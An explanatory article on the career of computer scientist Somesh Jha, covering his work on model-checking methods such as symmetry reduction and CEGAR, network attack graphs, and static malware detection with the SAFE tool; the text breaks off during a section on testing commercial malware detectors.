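# Somesh Jha's career: from formal verification at Carnegie Mellon to machine-learning security at Wisconsin

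## Education, posts, honours and collaborators

Somesh Jha is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he holds the Sheldon B. Lubar Chair in Computer Sciences. He began in formal verification, applied its methods to computer security, and since the mid-2010s has worked mostly on the security and privacy of machine learning. He helped create counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method for checking systems too large to examine state by state. He also co-wrote several of the most cited early papers on attacks against machine-learning models.

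Formal verification means proving that a precise model of a system has a stated property, instead of testing samples of the system's behaviour. Model checking is an automatic form of formal verification in which a program explores the states the system can reach and reports whether the property holds. If the property fails, the program returns a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it.

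### Delhi and Carnegie Mellon

Jha earned a B.Tech in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi in 1985, according to the institute's *Distinguished Alumni Awards*. He received his doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University in October 1996. His adviser was Edmund Clarke, who co-invented model checking and later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

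The thesis, which Academic Tree's *Somesh Jha* lists as *Symmetry and Induction in Model Checking*, was about ways to avoid searching every state of a system built from many similar parts. Clarke, Stephen Brookes, Daniel Jackson and Robert Kurshan made up the committee. Kurshan and Jha shared a prize in 2015. Jackson, who created the software-modelling language Alloy, became a Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in the same year as Jha.

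By then Jha had worked on real hardware designs. In a 1995 journal paper, he, Clarke and others verified the cache coherence protocol of Futurebus+, a standard for connecting a computer's processors and memories. Such a protocol keeps the processors' separate copies of the same data consistent.

### Option pricing, 1998–2001

Between his doctorate and his first years in Wisconsin, Jha also published in finance. Exaly's bibliographic listing *Somesh Jha* (2024) includes three papers on option pricing, published in the *Journal of Computational Finance* (1998), the *Review of Derivatives Research* (1999) and *Mathematical Finance* (2001). Prasad Chalasani co-wrote all three.

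An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. Holders can use a European option only on its final date and an American option at any time up to that date. An Asian option's payoff depends on the asset's average price over the period, which makes the calculation much harder.

A standard way to price an option is a binomial lattice, in which the asset's price moves up or down by a fixed proportion at each step. Suppose a share starts at 100 and rises or falls by 10 per cent. It can rise to 110 and then fall to 99, or fall to 90 and then rise to 99. An ordinary European option depends only on the final price, so both paths can share one entry in the lattice. An Asian option depends on the average price, which is 103 on the first path and about 96.3 on the second. With a fixed price of 100, the option pays 3 on the first path and nothing on the second, so a program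 that prices it has to treat the two paths separately. After 30 steps the lattice has 31 possible final prices but more than a billion paths.

The 1998 paper gave approximations for Asian options with European-style exercise. The 1999 paper covered American-style exercise, using a refined lattice that splits each price into finer entries according to the averages of the paths that reach it. In the 2001 paper, Chalasani and Jha studied American options in markets with transaction costs, using randomized stopping times, which are rules that leave the moment of exercise partly to chance.

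The obstacle in the Asian case is close to the one Jha knew from model checking, where a short description expands into far more possibilities than a computer can list. On his university home page, Jha calls computational finance a "peripheral interest" and adds that he has not been active in it for several years. The three papers had 40, 25 and 24 citations in Exaly's count of February 2024.

### Wisconsin from 2000

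Jha joined the Wisconsin faculty in 2000 and in 2005 won a CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for faculty early in their careers, according to Smith's *Barford, Jha named ACM Distinguished Scientists* (2014). The grant was for work on malicious behaviour in commodity software, which organisations buy ready-made. According to the grant abstract, which Neurotree reproduces, buyers have only the executable file and cannot check the source code for hidden functions or exploitable flaws. Jha proposed to work on intrusion detection systems that compare a running program with a model of how it should behave. He planned to make the models more precise and develop techniques for analysing them. The grant ran until 2011.

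Jha also co-founded NovaShield, a Madison anti-malware firm that grew out of the same line of work. Hines (2008), in *NSF-funded Anti-Malware Vendor Launches*, reported the firm's first commercial product in November 2008, when Jha was an associate professor and NovaShield's chief scientist. WisBusiness' *NovaShield Receives National Science Foundation Grant for Breakthrough Malware Detection Technology* dates the firm's first NSF small-business grant, of about $150,000, to January 2007. A second grant brought the total to $649,994, according to inknowvation's *SBIR-STTR Award* (2008), which also records the firm's other name, Securitas Technologies. Hao Wang was the principal investigator. WARF, the foundation that licenses the university's inventions, lists Jha and Wang in its notice *SAFE* as the inventors of a malware detector that monitors what programs do on a user's machine.

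The NSF grants that followed roughly show how Jha's subjects changed. One from 2009 funded tools that add security checks to existing programs, and several between 2011 and 2016 dealt with smartphones and their applications. Two from 2018 were about machine learning. The first, which Jha held with his Wisconsin colleague Xiaojin Zhu, aimed to bring formal methods into every stage of designing a machine-learning system, from choosing data to deployment. The second helped establish the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a group of researchers at several universities. The center's programme covered attacks on trained models, attacks that corrupt the training data, and abuses of models that generate fake content.

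Jha was a full professor by December 2014 and held the Lubar title by January 2022. UW–Madison's *CDIS Endowed Chairs & Professorships* also lists Stephen Wright, who works on optimisation, under the Lubar Chair. Jha was also a member of the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid for a time, and some of his papers from 2025 and 2026 list Google as an affiliation.

### Honours

The ACM, the main professional society in computing, named Jha a Distinguished Scientist in December 2014. He was one of 49 people promoted that year to the grade of Distinguished Member, which the ACM limits to a tenth of its membership. Mark Hill, then chair of the Wisconsin department, called Jha "a leader in security, especially via formal methods".

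Jha's next honour was for work in his earliest field, formal verification. In 2015 he shared the annual award of the conference on Computer-Aided Verification (CAV), which recognises fundamental contributions that are between five and twenty-five years old. He shared the award and its $10,000 with Clarke, Orna Grumberg, Ronald Hardin, Yuan Lu, Kurshan, Helmut Veith and Zvi Harel. It recognised two related achievements, the formulation of CEGAR and localization reduction, which checks a property on only the relevant part of a system. Clarke, Grumberg, Jha, Lu and Veith had written the CEGAR paper together.

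Jha then received three fellowships within about five years, for different reasons. The ACM made him a Fellow in 2016 "for contributions to verification, programming languages, and software engineering", according to the announcement carried by HPCwire (2016). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) chose him as a Fellow for 2018, one of 296 members its board elevated, as IEEE Computer Society (2017) announced in December 2017. He was chosen for applying formal methods to security, according to *2018 Newly Elevated Fellows* (2018). The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society, included him among the new Fellows it presented in January 2022. UW–Madison reported that the AAAS chose him for contributions to formal methods and information security, particularly "adapting techniques from formal methods to devise rigorous ...".

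The ACM's fellowship citation doesn't mention security, although by 2016 Jha had spent most of his time at Wisconsin working on it. The ACM described him as someone who makes tools for reasoning about programs, while the AAAS honoured him for bringing those tools to security, where researchers had often done without them. The difference is only weak evidence of how either body ranked his papers, because fellowship citations are one line long and committees tend to write them from a nomination. Still, neither the ACM nor the IEEE nor the AAAS mentioned machine learning, the field of his most cited work.

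In 2025 the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) gave a test-of-time award to a 2015 paper by Matt Fredrikson, Jha and Thomas Ristenpart. ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS The Test-of-Time Award* lists it as one of three winners. The paper is about model inversion, which uses a trained model's outputs to infer private information about the people in its data.

IIT Delhi had meanwhile given Jha its Distinguished Alumni Award for 2021, for his teaching and research.

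Citation counts suggest that Jha is most widely known for his work on machine learning, though the totals vary greatly between databases. In January 2022 Google Scholar listed more than 40,000 citations for him and an h-index of 89, meaning that 89 of his papers had at least 89 citations each. Exaly, which covers only 38 of his papers, listed 7,498 citations in February 2024. Nearly two thirds of these were to three papers on attacks against machine-learning models, published between 2015 and 2017. The 2003 journal version of the CEGAR paper had 798. Machine learning has many more authors than verification, and its papers collect citations faster, so the gap is a poor guide to the relative merit of the work.

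### Collaborators and students

In the 1990s Jha worked mainly with Clarke and Clarke's other collaborators, including Grumberg, Lu and Veith. He continued to collaborate with Carnegie Mellon researchers after he moved to Wisconsin. With Jeannette Wing and her student Oleg Sheyner, he worked on attack graphs, diagrams of the sequences of steps an intruder can take to reach a goal in a network.

At Wisconsin, Jha worked closely with Thomas Reps, a specialist in program analysis. From 2005 to 2009 the two held an NSF grant for work on deciding who may use a shared computing resource and on finding security flaws in programs. They proposed to approach both problems with weighted pushdown systems, a mathematical model of programs whose procedures call one another, so that an improvement for one problem could also help with the other. In the same decade Jha worked with Cristian Estan on matching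 network traffic quickly against descriptions of known attacks. He also worked with David Brumley, James Newsome and Dawn Song on generating such descriptions automatically from the flaw that an attack exploits.

Patrick McDaniel became Jha's main collaborator in the 2010s. The two first analysed Android applications with Damien Octeau, then studied adversarial examples with Nicolas Papernot, then McDaniel's doctoral student. McDaniel has since moved to Wisconsin, where he holds a named professorship in the same school as Jha.

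Of Jha's own doctoral students, Mihai Christodorescu, who finished in 2007, has worked with him the longest. By then the two had published a method for testing malware detectors (2004) and a way to improve detection by first undoing the changes that malware authors make to disguise their code (2007). A 2008 paper, with Mila Dalla Preda as first author, formally defined malware detection in terms of what a program does when it runs. Christodorescu was again a co-author in 2025, when Jha was writing about the security of AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as a browser or a file system.

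Vinod Ganapathy, who also graduated in 2007, worked with Jha on adding authorization checks to programs designed without them. Academic Tree also lists Louis Kruger (2011) and Daniel Luchaup (2015). Luchaup's papers range from parallel pattern matching on network traffic, with Estan, to analyzing Android applications, with Octeau. Fredrikson, first author of the model-inversion paper, was another of Jha's doctoral students.

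More recent dissertations under Jha are on machine learning. Ashish Hooda, advised by Jha and Kassem Fawaz, wrote on the security of real-world machine-learning systems. *Celebrating Computer Sciences' PhD students* (Robey, 2025) lists Hooda among the 2024–25 graduates. By mid-2026, UW–Madison counted thirty PhD graduates under Jha, the thirtieth being Jihye Choi.

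## Checking systems with too many states to list

A model checker has to account for every state a system can reach, and the number of states grows much faster than the system. A system of n processes with k states each can have up to kⁿ states. Ten processes with three states each have 59,049 combinations, and twenty have almost 3.5 billion. This growth is called the state explosion problem. In his 1996 thesis, Jha addressed it with symmetry and induction. CEGAR, which followed in 2000, uses abstraction.

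Model checkers had already stopped storing states one at a time. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), trace the change to the autumn of 1987, when Ken McMillan, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, represented sets of states with binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram describes a set as a series of yes-or-no questions about the system's variables and merges identical parts. The set of states in which a certain bit is 1 needs only one question, however many other bits the system has. McMillan could check some examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised the figure above 10¹²⁰. But the size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of the questions, and some sets have no small diagram in any order. Model checkers still often could not handle large industrial designs.

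### Symmetry

Many systems contain identical parts, such as several processors on one bus. Swapping two identical parts changes the description of a state but not what the system can do next. Jha's method groups states that differ only by such swaps, and the model checker explores one state from each group. Clarke, Enders, Filkorn and Jha also published the work on symmetry as a journal paper in 1996.

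Four interchangeable processes, each of which is idle, waiting or active, have 3⁴ = 81 possible states together. A state in which process 2 is active and the rest are idle is equivalent to one in which process 3 is active and the rest are idle. Two states are equivalent whenever they have the same numbers of idle, waiting and active processes. There are 15 possible sets of these numbers for four processes, so the 81 states fall into 15 groups. Twenty processes have 3.5 billion states but only 231 groups.

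This reduction doesn't change the result of the check as long as the property treats the parts alike, as "no two processes are ever active at once" does. "Process 2 eventually becomes active" singles out one process, so the model checker can't swap process 2 with the others when checking it.

Jha tried the method on the Futurebus+ cache coherence protocol, which he had helped to verify in 1995. One model had four processors and eight cache lines, the blocks of data that processors copy from memory. Using symmetry reduced the largest decision diagram from 121,475 nodes to 8,986 and the checking time from 5,911 seconds to 424. For twelve cache lines, Jha reported a result only with symmetry.

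Jha wrote in the thesis that the saving is the number of processors multiplied by the number of cache lines, which would be a factor of 32 with eight cache lines. His table shows a factor of about 13.5 in nodes and 14 in time. The gap isn't very surprising, because a decision diagram doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of states it encodes, but it makes the product a poor predictor of what a user would gain.

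Finding the groups is hard. When all the parts are interchangeable and the program handles one state at a time, it can sort the parts' conditions into a fixed order and use the sorted version as the representative. But real systems often allow only some swaps. Parts arranged in a ring, for example, can all move round by one place, but two of them can't trade places on their own. For arbitrary sets of swaps, deciding whether two states belong to the same group is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes, a problem for which no fast general algorithm was known. When the program uses decision diagrams, the diagram that links each state to its representative can also grow exponentially with the number of parts, which is the kind of growth that grouping states was meant to avoid.

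Jha addressed this by allowing several representatives per group. In the example of four processes, the program could skip the full sort and make at most one swap, to put an active process in first place if there is one. That leaves 27 states with an active process in first place and 16 with no active process, for a total of 43 representatives instead of 15. The model is still about half its original size, and the rule for choosing representatives is much simpler. The answer remains correct because every representative behaves like the states it stands for.

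Other developers also used symmetry in their model checkers. *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking* (Miller, Donaldson and Calder, 2006) lists several widely used model checkers that support some form of it, and one, SMC, that was built mainly for highly symmetric systems.

### Families of any size

Symmetry makes a system with twenty processes easier to check, but the result applies only to a system of that size. Designers usually want a protocol to work for any number of participants. Jha, Clarke and Grumberg studied parameterized networks, which are families of systems that differ only in their number of processes. They looked for an invariant, a single small process whose behaviour covers that of every member of the family.

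A token ring shows how this works. Processes are arranged in a circle and pass round one token, and only the process that holds the token may enter its critical section, the part of its program that uses a shared resource. The designer wants to prove that, in a ring of any size, two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time.

In a simplified version of the argument, the invariant stands for a stretch of the ring and records only whether the token is inside that stretch. If it is, at most one process there may be in its critical section. If it isn't, none may be. The proof then has three parts:

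1. A single process behaves as the invariant allows.
2. If one more process joins a stretch that the invariant already covers, the invariant also covers the longer stretch. The token may now pass between the old stretch and the new process, but from outside this looks like a token that hasn't left yet.
3. A model checker examines a small ring made of one ordinary process, which starts with the token, and one copy of the invariant. It confirms that the two sides are never in a critical section together. It also confirms that a token never enters the stretch while another is inside, which the second part takes for granted.

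By induction, the property holds for rings of every size, although the model checker has examined only one small system. The hard part is finding an invariant that allows enough behaviour to cover the longer stretch, but not so much that the final check fails even though the real rings are safe. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every family of systems.

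### The CEGAR loop

Both methods in the thesis depend on repeated parts. Many designs have few of them, or treat similar parts differently, for example by giving some components priority on a bus. Abstraction applies more widely. It merges states that really do differ, in the hope that the difference is irrelevant to the property. Engineers usually chose what to merge by hand, which took skill and time. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), automated the choice with a loop:

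1. Build a small abstract model by merging states.
2. Run a model checker on the abstract model. If the property holds, stop, because it also holds for the real system.
3. If the model checker returns a counterexample, try to follow it in the real system. If this succeeds, report an error.
4. If it fails, split the merged state that made the false run possible and return to step 2.

Their small example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to check is that the light always eventually turns red again. Suppose the abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The real light can move from green to yellow, so the abstract light can move from "go" to "go", and it can repeat that move forever. The model checker therefore returns the run red, go, go, go and so on, which never returns to red.

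The real light can't follow this run. It moves from red to green to yellow, and then it can only return to red. The counterexample is therefore false, or "spurious" in the authors' term. "Go" has a transition to itself because green moves to yellow, but the real light can't continue the run from yellow, so the program has to separate the two states. That restores the original three-state light, and the property holds. Abstraction saves no states in a system this small, but in a large design most of the merged states can stay merged.

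The program draws a transition from one merged state to another in the abstract model whenever any member of the first has a transition to any member of the second. Every run of the real system therefore has a matching run in the abstract model. A pass is trustworthy because a property that holds on all abstract runs must also hold on all real ones. The abstract model usually has extra runs, so a failure may come from behaviour that the real system lacks.

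The guarantee holds only if merged states agree on the facts that the property mentions, so an abstraction for the traffic light may not merge red with anything else. The property must also concern all runs. "It is possible for the light to turn green" is true if the light turns green in just one run, and the abstract model might contain such a run even if the real system does not.

The program builds the first abstraction from the conditions in the text of the design and in the property. It merges two states if each condition is either true in both or false in both. Suppose the variables x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the only conditions on them are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine pairs of values then fall into five groups. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) go together because x = y is true for both and the other two conditions are false for both. Abstracting x and y together keeps facts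 such as x < y, which abstracting each variable separately could lose.

### Splitting a merged state

A twelve-state example in the 2000 paper shows how the program finds where to split. The abstraction merges states 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 to 12, and the model checker returns a run through all four groups in order. The program follows the run forward in the real system, tracking every state it could be in. It starts with states 1, 2 and 3, moves to 4, 5 and 6, and can then reach only 9. State 9 has no transition to the last group, so the run is false.

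The third group has to split. In the terms of the 2003 version, state 9 is a dead end because real runs reach it but can't continue to the last group. State 7 is bad because it has a transition to the last group but real runs never reach it. State 8 is irrelevant because real runs don't reach it and it has no transition to the last group. Once states 9 and 7 are in different groups, the false run disappears.

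Counterexamples that loop forever, like the one for the traffic light, need more care. The program unrolls the loop and follows it as an ordinary run. A run that visits a group more times than the group has members must have repeated a real state, so the size of the smallest group in the loop limits how many passes the program has to follow.

State 8 could go with either 7 or 9. The choice hardly matters in this example, but it can matter a great deal in a real design. Because the abstraction works on clusters of variables, the program can't separate individual states freely. It has to separate values of some variable, which may also split groups elsewhere. The ideal is the coarsest refinement, the one that removes the false run and creates the fewest new groups. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows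 only polynomially with the size of the problem. The problem becomes easy if there are no irrelevant states.

Their program therefore uses a heuristic that puts all the irrelevant states with the bad ones and finds the coarsest split under that restriction. The result may have more groups than necessary, but it always removes the false counterexample. In 2003 Clarke and colleagues added that fast algorithms probably cannot find even a good approximation of the smallest refinement.

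If the system is finite, the program must eventually stop, because it can split groups only until each contains a single state. For properties whose counterexamples are plain runs or loops, the program then either proves the property or finds a real error. It can still run out of memory or time, because in the worst case it splits every group into single states and ends up with the original model.

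### Results and precursors

For the 2003 paper, the authors compared their program with NuSMV, an existing model checker. They had added a simpler reduction to NuSMV that deletes variables that don't affect the property. They ran both programs on a 200 MHz PC. The node counts below are the extra decision-diagram nodes needed during the check itself.

| Design | Seconds, NuSMV | Seconds, CEGAR | Nodes, NuSMV | Nodes, CEGAR |
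|---|---|---|---|---|
| gigamax | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1,822 | 816 |
| guidance | 35 | 30 | 30,467 | 10,670 |
| waterpress | 273 | 170 | 129,595 | 3,335 |
| PCI bus | 2,343 | 546 | 926,443 | 350,226 |
| Industrial 1 | 99 | 9 | 860,399 | 212,922 |
| Industrial 2 | 486 | 33 | 2,164,025 | 624,600 |
| Industrial 3 | 617 | 15 | 2,386,682 | 364,802 |

The speedup was slight on the two quickest designs and large on the industrial ones, where the third check ran about 40 times as fast. Building the abstract model sometimes took up to 58 per cent more memory than building the ordinary one, but the check that followed needed much less.

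The hardest test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The model had about 500 one-bit latches, so it had up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, a number with 151 digits. NuSMV with the simpler reduction failed to verify it, and so did another leading model checker. The CEGAR program abstracted 144 of about 350 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a subtle error that no one had discovered before.

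However, people had already done much of the abstraction before the program started. The full design had about 61,500 lines of code. The aim was to check transactions on the chip's buses, so the model left out three operational units, which reduced the design to about 4,000 registers. Fujitsu's engineers then removed the data path, the circuits that carry data but don't control the transactions. The experiment shows that CEGAR could finish a job that other tools could not, on a model that experts had already simplified.

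Robert Kurshan had used false counterexamples to improve models before the 2000 paper. His method, localization reduction, started with the parts of a system closest to the property being checked and let all other variables take any value at any time. If a counterexample was false, the method brought more variables back. Each variable was either fully present or fully absent. Clarke, Jha and their co-authors allowed intermediate degrees, so a refinement could restore one distinction between a variable's values without restoring the whole variable. They credited Kurshan in the paper.

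### CEGAR in current tools

CEGAR soon spread from hardware to software. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) lists SLAM and BLAST among the early systems that established its use in software. These tools use predicate abstraction, which replaces a program's variables with a short list of true-or-false facts about them, such as "x is greater than y". When a counterexample turns out to be false, the tool adds a fact that rules it out.

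Many tools find the new fact by Craig interpolation, a technique from logic that *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes as very suitable for combining with CEGAR. Suppose a program sets x to 5, sets y to x + 1, and reports an error if y is negative. An abstraction that ignores both values contains a false run to the error. The fact "y is not negative" follows from the first two steps, contradicts the error condition, and involves only y, the variable those steps share with the error check. The tool can add this fact and still ignore the exact values of x and y.

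The loop may never end when the system is software, because a program can have infinitely many states and the tool can keep adding facts without reaching an answer. *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025), which applies CEGAR to C programs in embedded devices, therefore lists three outcomes: a proof, a real counterexample, or a timeout that leaves the question open.

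The annual Competition on Software Verification gives an idea of how well such tools now perform. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that the 2026 competition evaluated 61 verifiers for C programs on 36,402 tasks. Their results leaflet, *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026), lists CEGAR among the entrants' techniques. Ultimate Automizer, which refines its model using error paths that turn out to be impossible, won the overall C category with 16,550 tasks solved. CPAchecker, which can combine predicate abstraction with several other analyses, came second. It solved more tasks, 21,632, but the ranking gives extra weight to tasks in small categories.

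Ultimate Automizer also produced three wrong proofs, while CPAchecker produced none. A pass on a sound abstraction is guaranteed to be correct only if the tool has no bugs and its model of the C language is accurate, and neither is certain for a large verifier.

Researchers also still adapt the loop for hardware. *NeuroAbs* (2026) presents a system that simplifies individual statements in a chip design before checking it. When a counterexample turns out to be false, the system removes the parts that are irrelevant to the failure. It then restores only the statements that caused the false alarm to their original form, which reduces the number of rounds the loop needs.

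## Finding an attacker's routes and malicious programs

Jha moved from verification to security by adding an intruder to the model. In the late 1990s he, Clarke and Will Marrero built Brutus, a model checker for security protocols, the message exchanges that computers use to prove their identity or agree on a secret key. The intruder in the model could intercept messages and make new ones from what it had learned, so a counterexample was an attack on the protocol. Attack graphs extended the approach from a single message exchange to a whole network.

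### Attack graphs

An intruder often combines several small weaknesses. A flaw in a web server may give access only to that server, but the server may be able to reach a database that the firewall hides from the internet. Scanning programs listed each machine's weaknesses, and analysts worked out by hand how an intruder could chain them. Diagrams of these chains could cover a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, by Sheyner and Wing, reproduces one drawn by security testers at Sandia National Laboratories.

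In 2002 Sheyner, Haines, Jha, Richard Lippmann and Wing published a way to generate these diagrams automatically. Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprint the paper along with a longer technical report by Jha, Sheyner and Wing. The user describes four things:

- the machines, with the services they run and their known weaknesses
- the connections between them, including what the firewall lets through and which machines accept logins from each other without a password
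- the intruder's level of control over each machine, which is none, that of an ordinary user, or full control
- the attack steps, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes

The user also states a safety property, such as "the intruder never gains full control of the database machine". Any run that breaks the property is a successful attack. An ordinary model checker returns one such run and stops, which suits a hardware designer who fixes the error and checks again. In *Scenario Graphs and Attack Graphs*, Sheyner (2004) explained that this works badly for network administrators because they can't remove every weakness, so they need to see all the routes before deciding which ones to spend money on blocking. Sheyner thanked Jha for "opening up the research" on attack graphs.

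Jha and his co-authors modified the model checker NuSMV to return every run that violates a security property. The modified checker first finds all the states the intruder can reach. It then works backwards from the states in which the intruder has won and keeps only the reachable states from which a win is still possible, together with the steps between them. Jha and his co-authors proved that the resulting graph contains every successful attack in the model, and that every state and step in it belongs to at least one.

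Their example network has two machines behind a firewall, one of which runs a database. The intruder starts from a computer outside the firewall. An intrusion detection system, which raises an alarm when it detects an attack, monitors traffic between the internet and both machines but not between the two machines. The intruder can do four things: take over a machine through a flaw in its remote-login service, make one machine trust another, log in using that trust, and exploit a local flaw to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary account.

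Jha and his co-authors asked whether the intruder could gain full control of the database machine without setting off the alarm. One route in the graph uses all four steps. The intruder takes over the first machine with a variant of the attack that the alarm system doesn't detect, makes the database machine trust the first one, logs in from there and then gains full control. The last three steps take place where the alarm system can't detect them.

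The model has 91 bits and so up to 2⁹¹ states, about 2.5 × 10²⁷, but the intruder can reach only 101 of them. The program took about five seconds on a 1 GHz PC. The researchers then added two machines, four kinds of attack step and several weaknesses. The larger model had 6,190 reachable states, and its attack graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. The program took two hours on this model, spending five minutes on model checking and the rest on generating the graph.

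### Choosing what to block

An administrator can't tell what to fix just by looking at a graph with 68,364 edges. Jha, Sheyner and Wing developed two ways to work this out from the graph and described them in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*.

The first finds the fewest attack steps that an administrator must block to break every route. Suppose the intruder has three routes, which use steps a and b, steps b and c, and steps c and d. No step is on all three routes, so one block isn't enough. Blocking b breaks the first two routes and blocking c breaks the third, so two blocks are enough. Blocking a and c would also work, as would b and d, so the administrator can choose whichever pair is easiest to block.

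Jha and his co-authors proved that finding the fewest steps to block so that no route remains is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. In that problem, the task is to find the fewest elements that include at least one from each of several sets. A fast method for either problem would give a fast method for the other, but none is known because both are NP-complete. Approximate methods for hitting sets also work on attack graphs. A greedy method repeatedly blocks the step that lies on the most unbroken routes.

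The greedy method can block more steps than necessary. Suppose there are six routes, with step x on routes 1 to 3, step y on routes 4 to 6, and step z on routes 2 to 5. Blocking x and y is enough. The greedy method blocks z first because it is on the most routes, and then has to block x for route 1 and y for route 6. In general, the method blocks at most the minimum number of steps times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of routes.

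In the example network, the intruder can reach the database without the remote takeover, but will set off the alarm. The intruder needs all three of the other kinds of step, so blocking any one of them protects the database. Administrators usually use measures such as patches and firewall rules, each of which may block several steps. Choosing the fewest measures to block a given set of steps is another hitting set problem.

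The second analysis calculates the intruder's chance of success. It treats the attack graph as a Markov decision process, a model in which someone chooses an action in each state and chance affects the result. The program gives the value 1 to states where the intruder has won. It then repeatedly updates the values of the other states until each equals the chance of winning from that state if the intruder makes the best choices. The result is a worst case for the defender, since a real intruder may not make the best choices.

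A modified version of the example sets the chance of detection at 80 per cent for the remote takeover, 50 per cent for creating false trust, 95 per cent for the login and 20 per cent for the local flaw. The intruder's best plan is to take over the first machine and do everything else from there. The alarm system can detect only the takeover, so the intruder has a 20 per cent chance of success.

An administrator can use the same calculation to compare defences. A monitor on the database machine would cover the last step and reduce the intruder's chance to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A monitor on the connection between the two machines would reduce it much further. The intruder's better route would then be to attack the database machine directly from outside, with a chance of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 that both the false trust and the login escape notice.

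These detection rates are arbitrary, and the ranking depends on them. If the monitor on the database machine caught the local flaw 95 per cent of the time instead of 20, the intruder's chance would fall to 0.01 and that monitor would be the better choice. The method still works if some of the probabilities are missing, but it can't correct wrong ones.

### Larger networks

Lippmann, who had co-written the 2002 paper, and Ingols later rated the scaling of its model-checking approach as poor, pointing to the jump in running time from seconds to hours in the 2002 experiment. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) found that no system had analysed a network of more than 20 machines, although large organisations needed to analyse networks of 10,000 to 100,000.

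Part of that jump came from a graph generator that the researchers were still improving. The deeper problem is that each state records everything the intruder has gained so far. If an intruder can take over 20 machines in any order, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations of captured machines, or more than a million.

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik had proposed a way round this in 2002. They assumed that no attack step destroys the conditions for another. A program can then record each gain once, so 20 machines need 20 entries instead of a million combinations. The running time grows only polynomially, although they still expected the method to handle hundreds of machines at most. The assumption excludes some attacks, such as those that shut down a service. In Jha and his co-authors' example network, every step adds trust or control, so the simpler method would have been enough.

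Lippmann and Ingols also recommended grouping similar machines so that, for example, two hundred office computers with the same weaknesses and connections can count as one. In 2006 they and Keith Piwowarski presented a new type of attack graph in *Practical Attack Graph Generation for Network Defense*. Their prototype processed simulated networks of more than 50,000 machines in under four minutes.

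The proof that an attack graph is complete covers only the steps that someone has described, and a faster program doesn't make that description more accurate. Lippmann and Ingols cite an estimate that working out the conditions and effects of a single weakness can take from ten minutes to two hours. They also give an example of an incomplete model, from a tool developed at George Mason University. In its analysis, removing a file-copying program from a server was enough to block a certain attack. The model didn't include the many other ways that an intruder who controls the server can bring in files.

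### Malicious programs in disguise

During the attack-graph work, Jha and Christodorescu were also applying ideas from verification to malicious software. They wanted to recognise a virus by what its instructions do. *Detecting Malicious Patterns in Executables via Model Checking* (Christodorescu, 2002) presented an early version of the project.

Antivirus programs mostly looked for signatures, which are sequences of bytes or instructions from known viruses. A signature finds an exact copy quickly, but many different sequences can produce the same behaviour. A program that adds 5 to a number could instead add 2 and then 3, keep the number in a different register (one of the processor's small storage slots), or do an irrelevant calculation between steps. Some viruses made such changes automatically whenever they copied themselves.

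Christodorescu and Jha (2003), in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, described a detector called SAFE, which examines a program without running it:

1. Existing tools turn the program's bytes into instructions and draw a control-flow graph for each procedure, showing which instructions can follow which. The order of the instructions in the file no longer matters.
2. SAFE labels the graph with general patterns, such as "copy a value" or "instruction with no effect".
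3. A separate description of the virus lists its steps in order, with placeholders instead of particular registers.
4. SAFE searches for a path through the program that matches the description, with each placeholder standing for the same register throughout.

For example, the description "copy A to B, then add 1 to B" matches a program that copies register 1 to register 2 and then adds 1 to register 2, but not one that makes the same copy and then adds 1 to register 3. The search resembles model checking, with the virus description as the forbidden behaviour. If SAFE finds a match, it returns the matching instructions, much as a model checker returns a counterexample.

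Christodorescu and Jha tested SAFE on four viruses, including Chernobyl, which had spread widely in 1998. Three commercial scanners, from Norton, McAfee and Command, detected all four in their original form but none after simple rewriting. SAFE detected the original and all nine rewritten versions of each virus. It raised no false alarms on four harmless programs or when checking each virus against the descriptions of the others.

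These are good results from a small test. The same researchers wrote both the detector and the program that disguised the viruses, and they left out disguises based on encryption. Four harmless programs are also too few to estimate the rate of false alarms reliably. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless program in five would still have about a 41 per cent chance of flagging none of the four.

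SAFE was also slow. On a 1 GHz machine, it took an average of about 2 seconds for a version of Chernobyl and 11 seconds for a version of Hare, another of the four viruses. A harmless program of 9 kilobytes took about 7 seconds, and one of about a megabyte took 16 minutes. These times exclude the existing tools used in the first step. The paper calls some of the times "unacceptably large".

### Testing commercial detectors

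The failure of the commercial scanners led to a larger study. In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) took eight Visual Basic viruses that products from Norton, Sophos and McAfee all detected in their original form. A program then generated between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus by renaming variables, adding irrelevant code, reordering instructions or encoding parts of the text.

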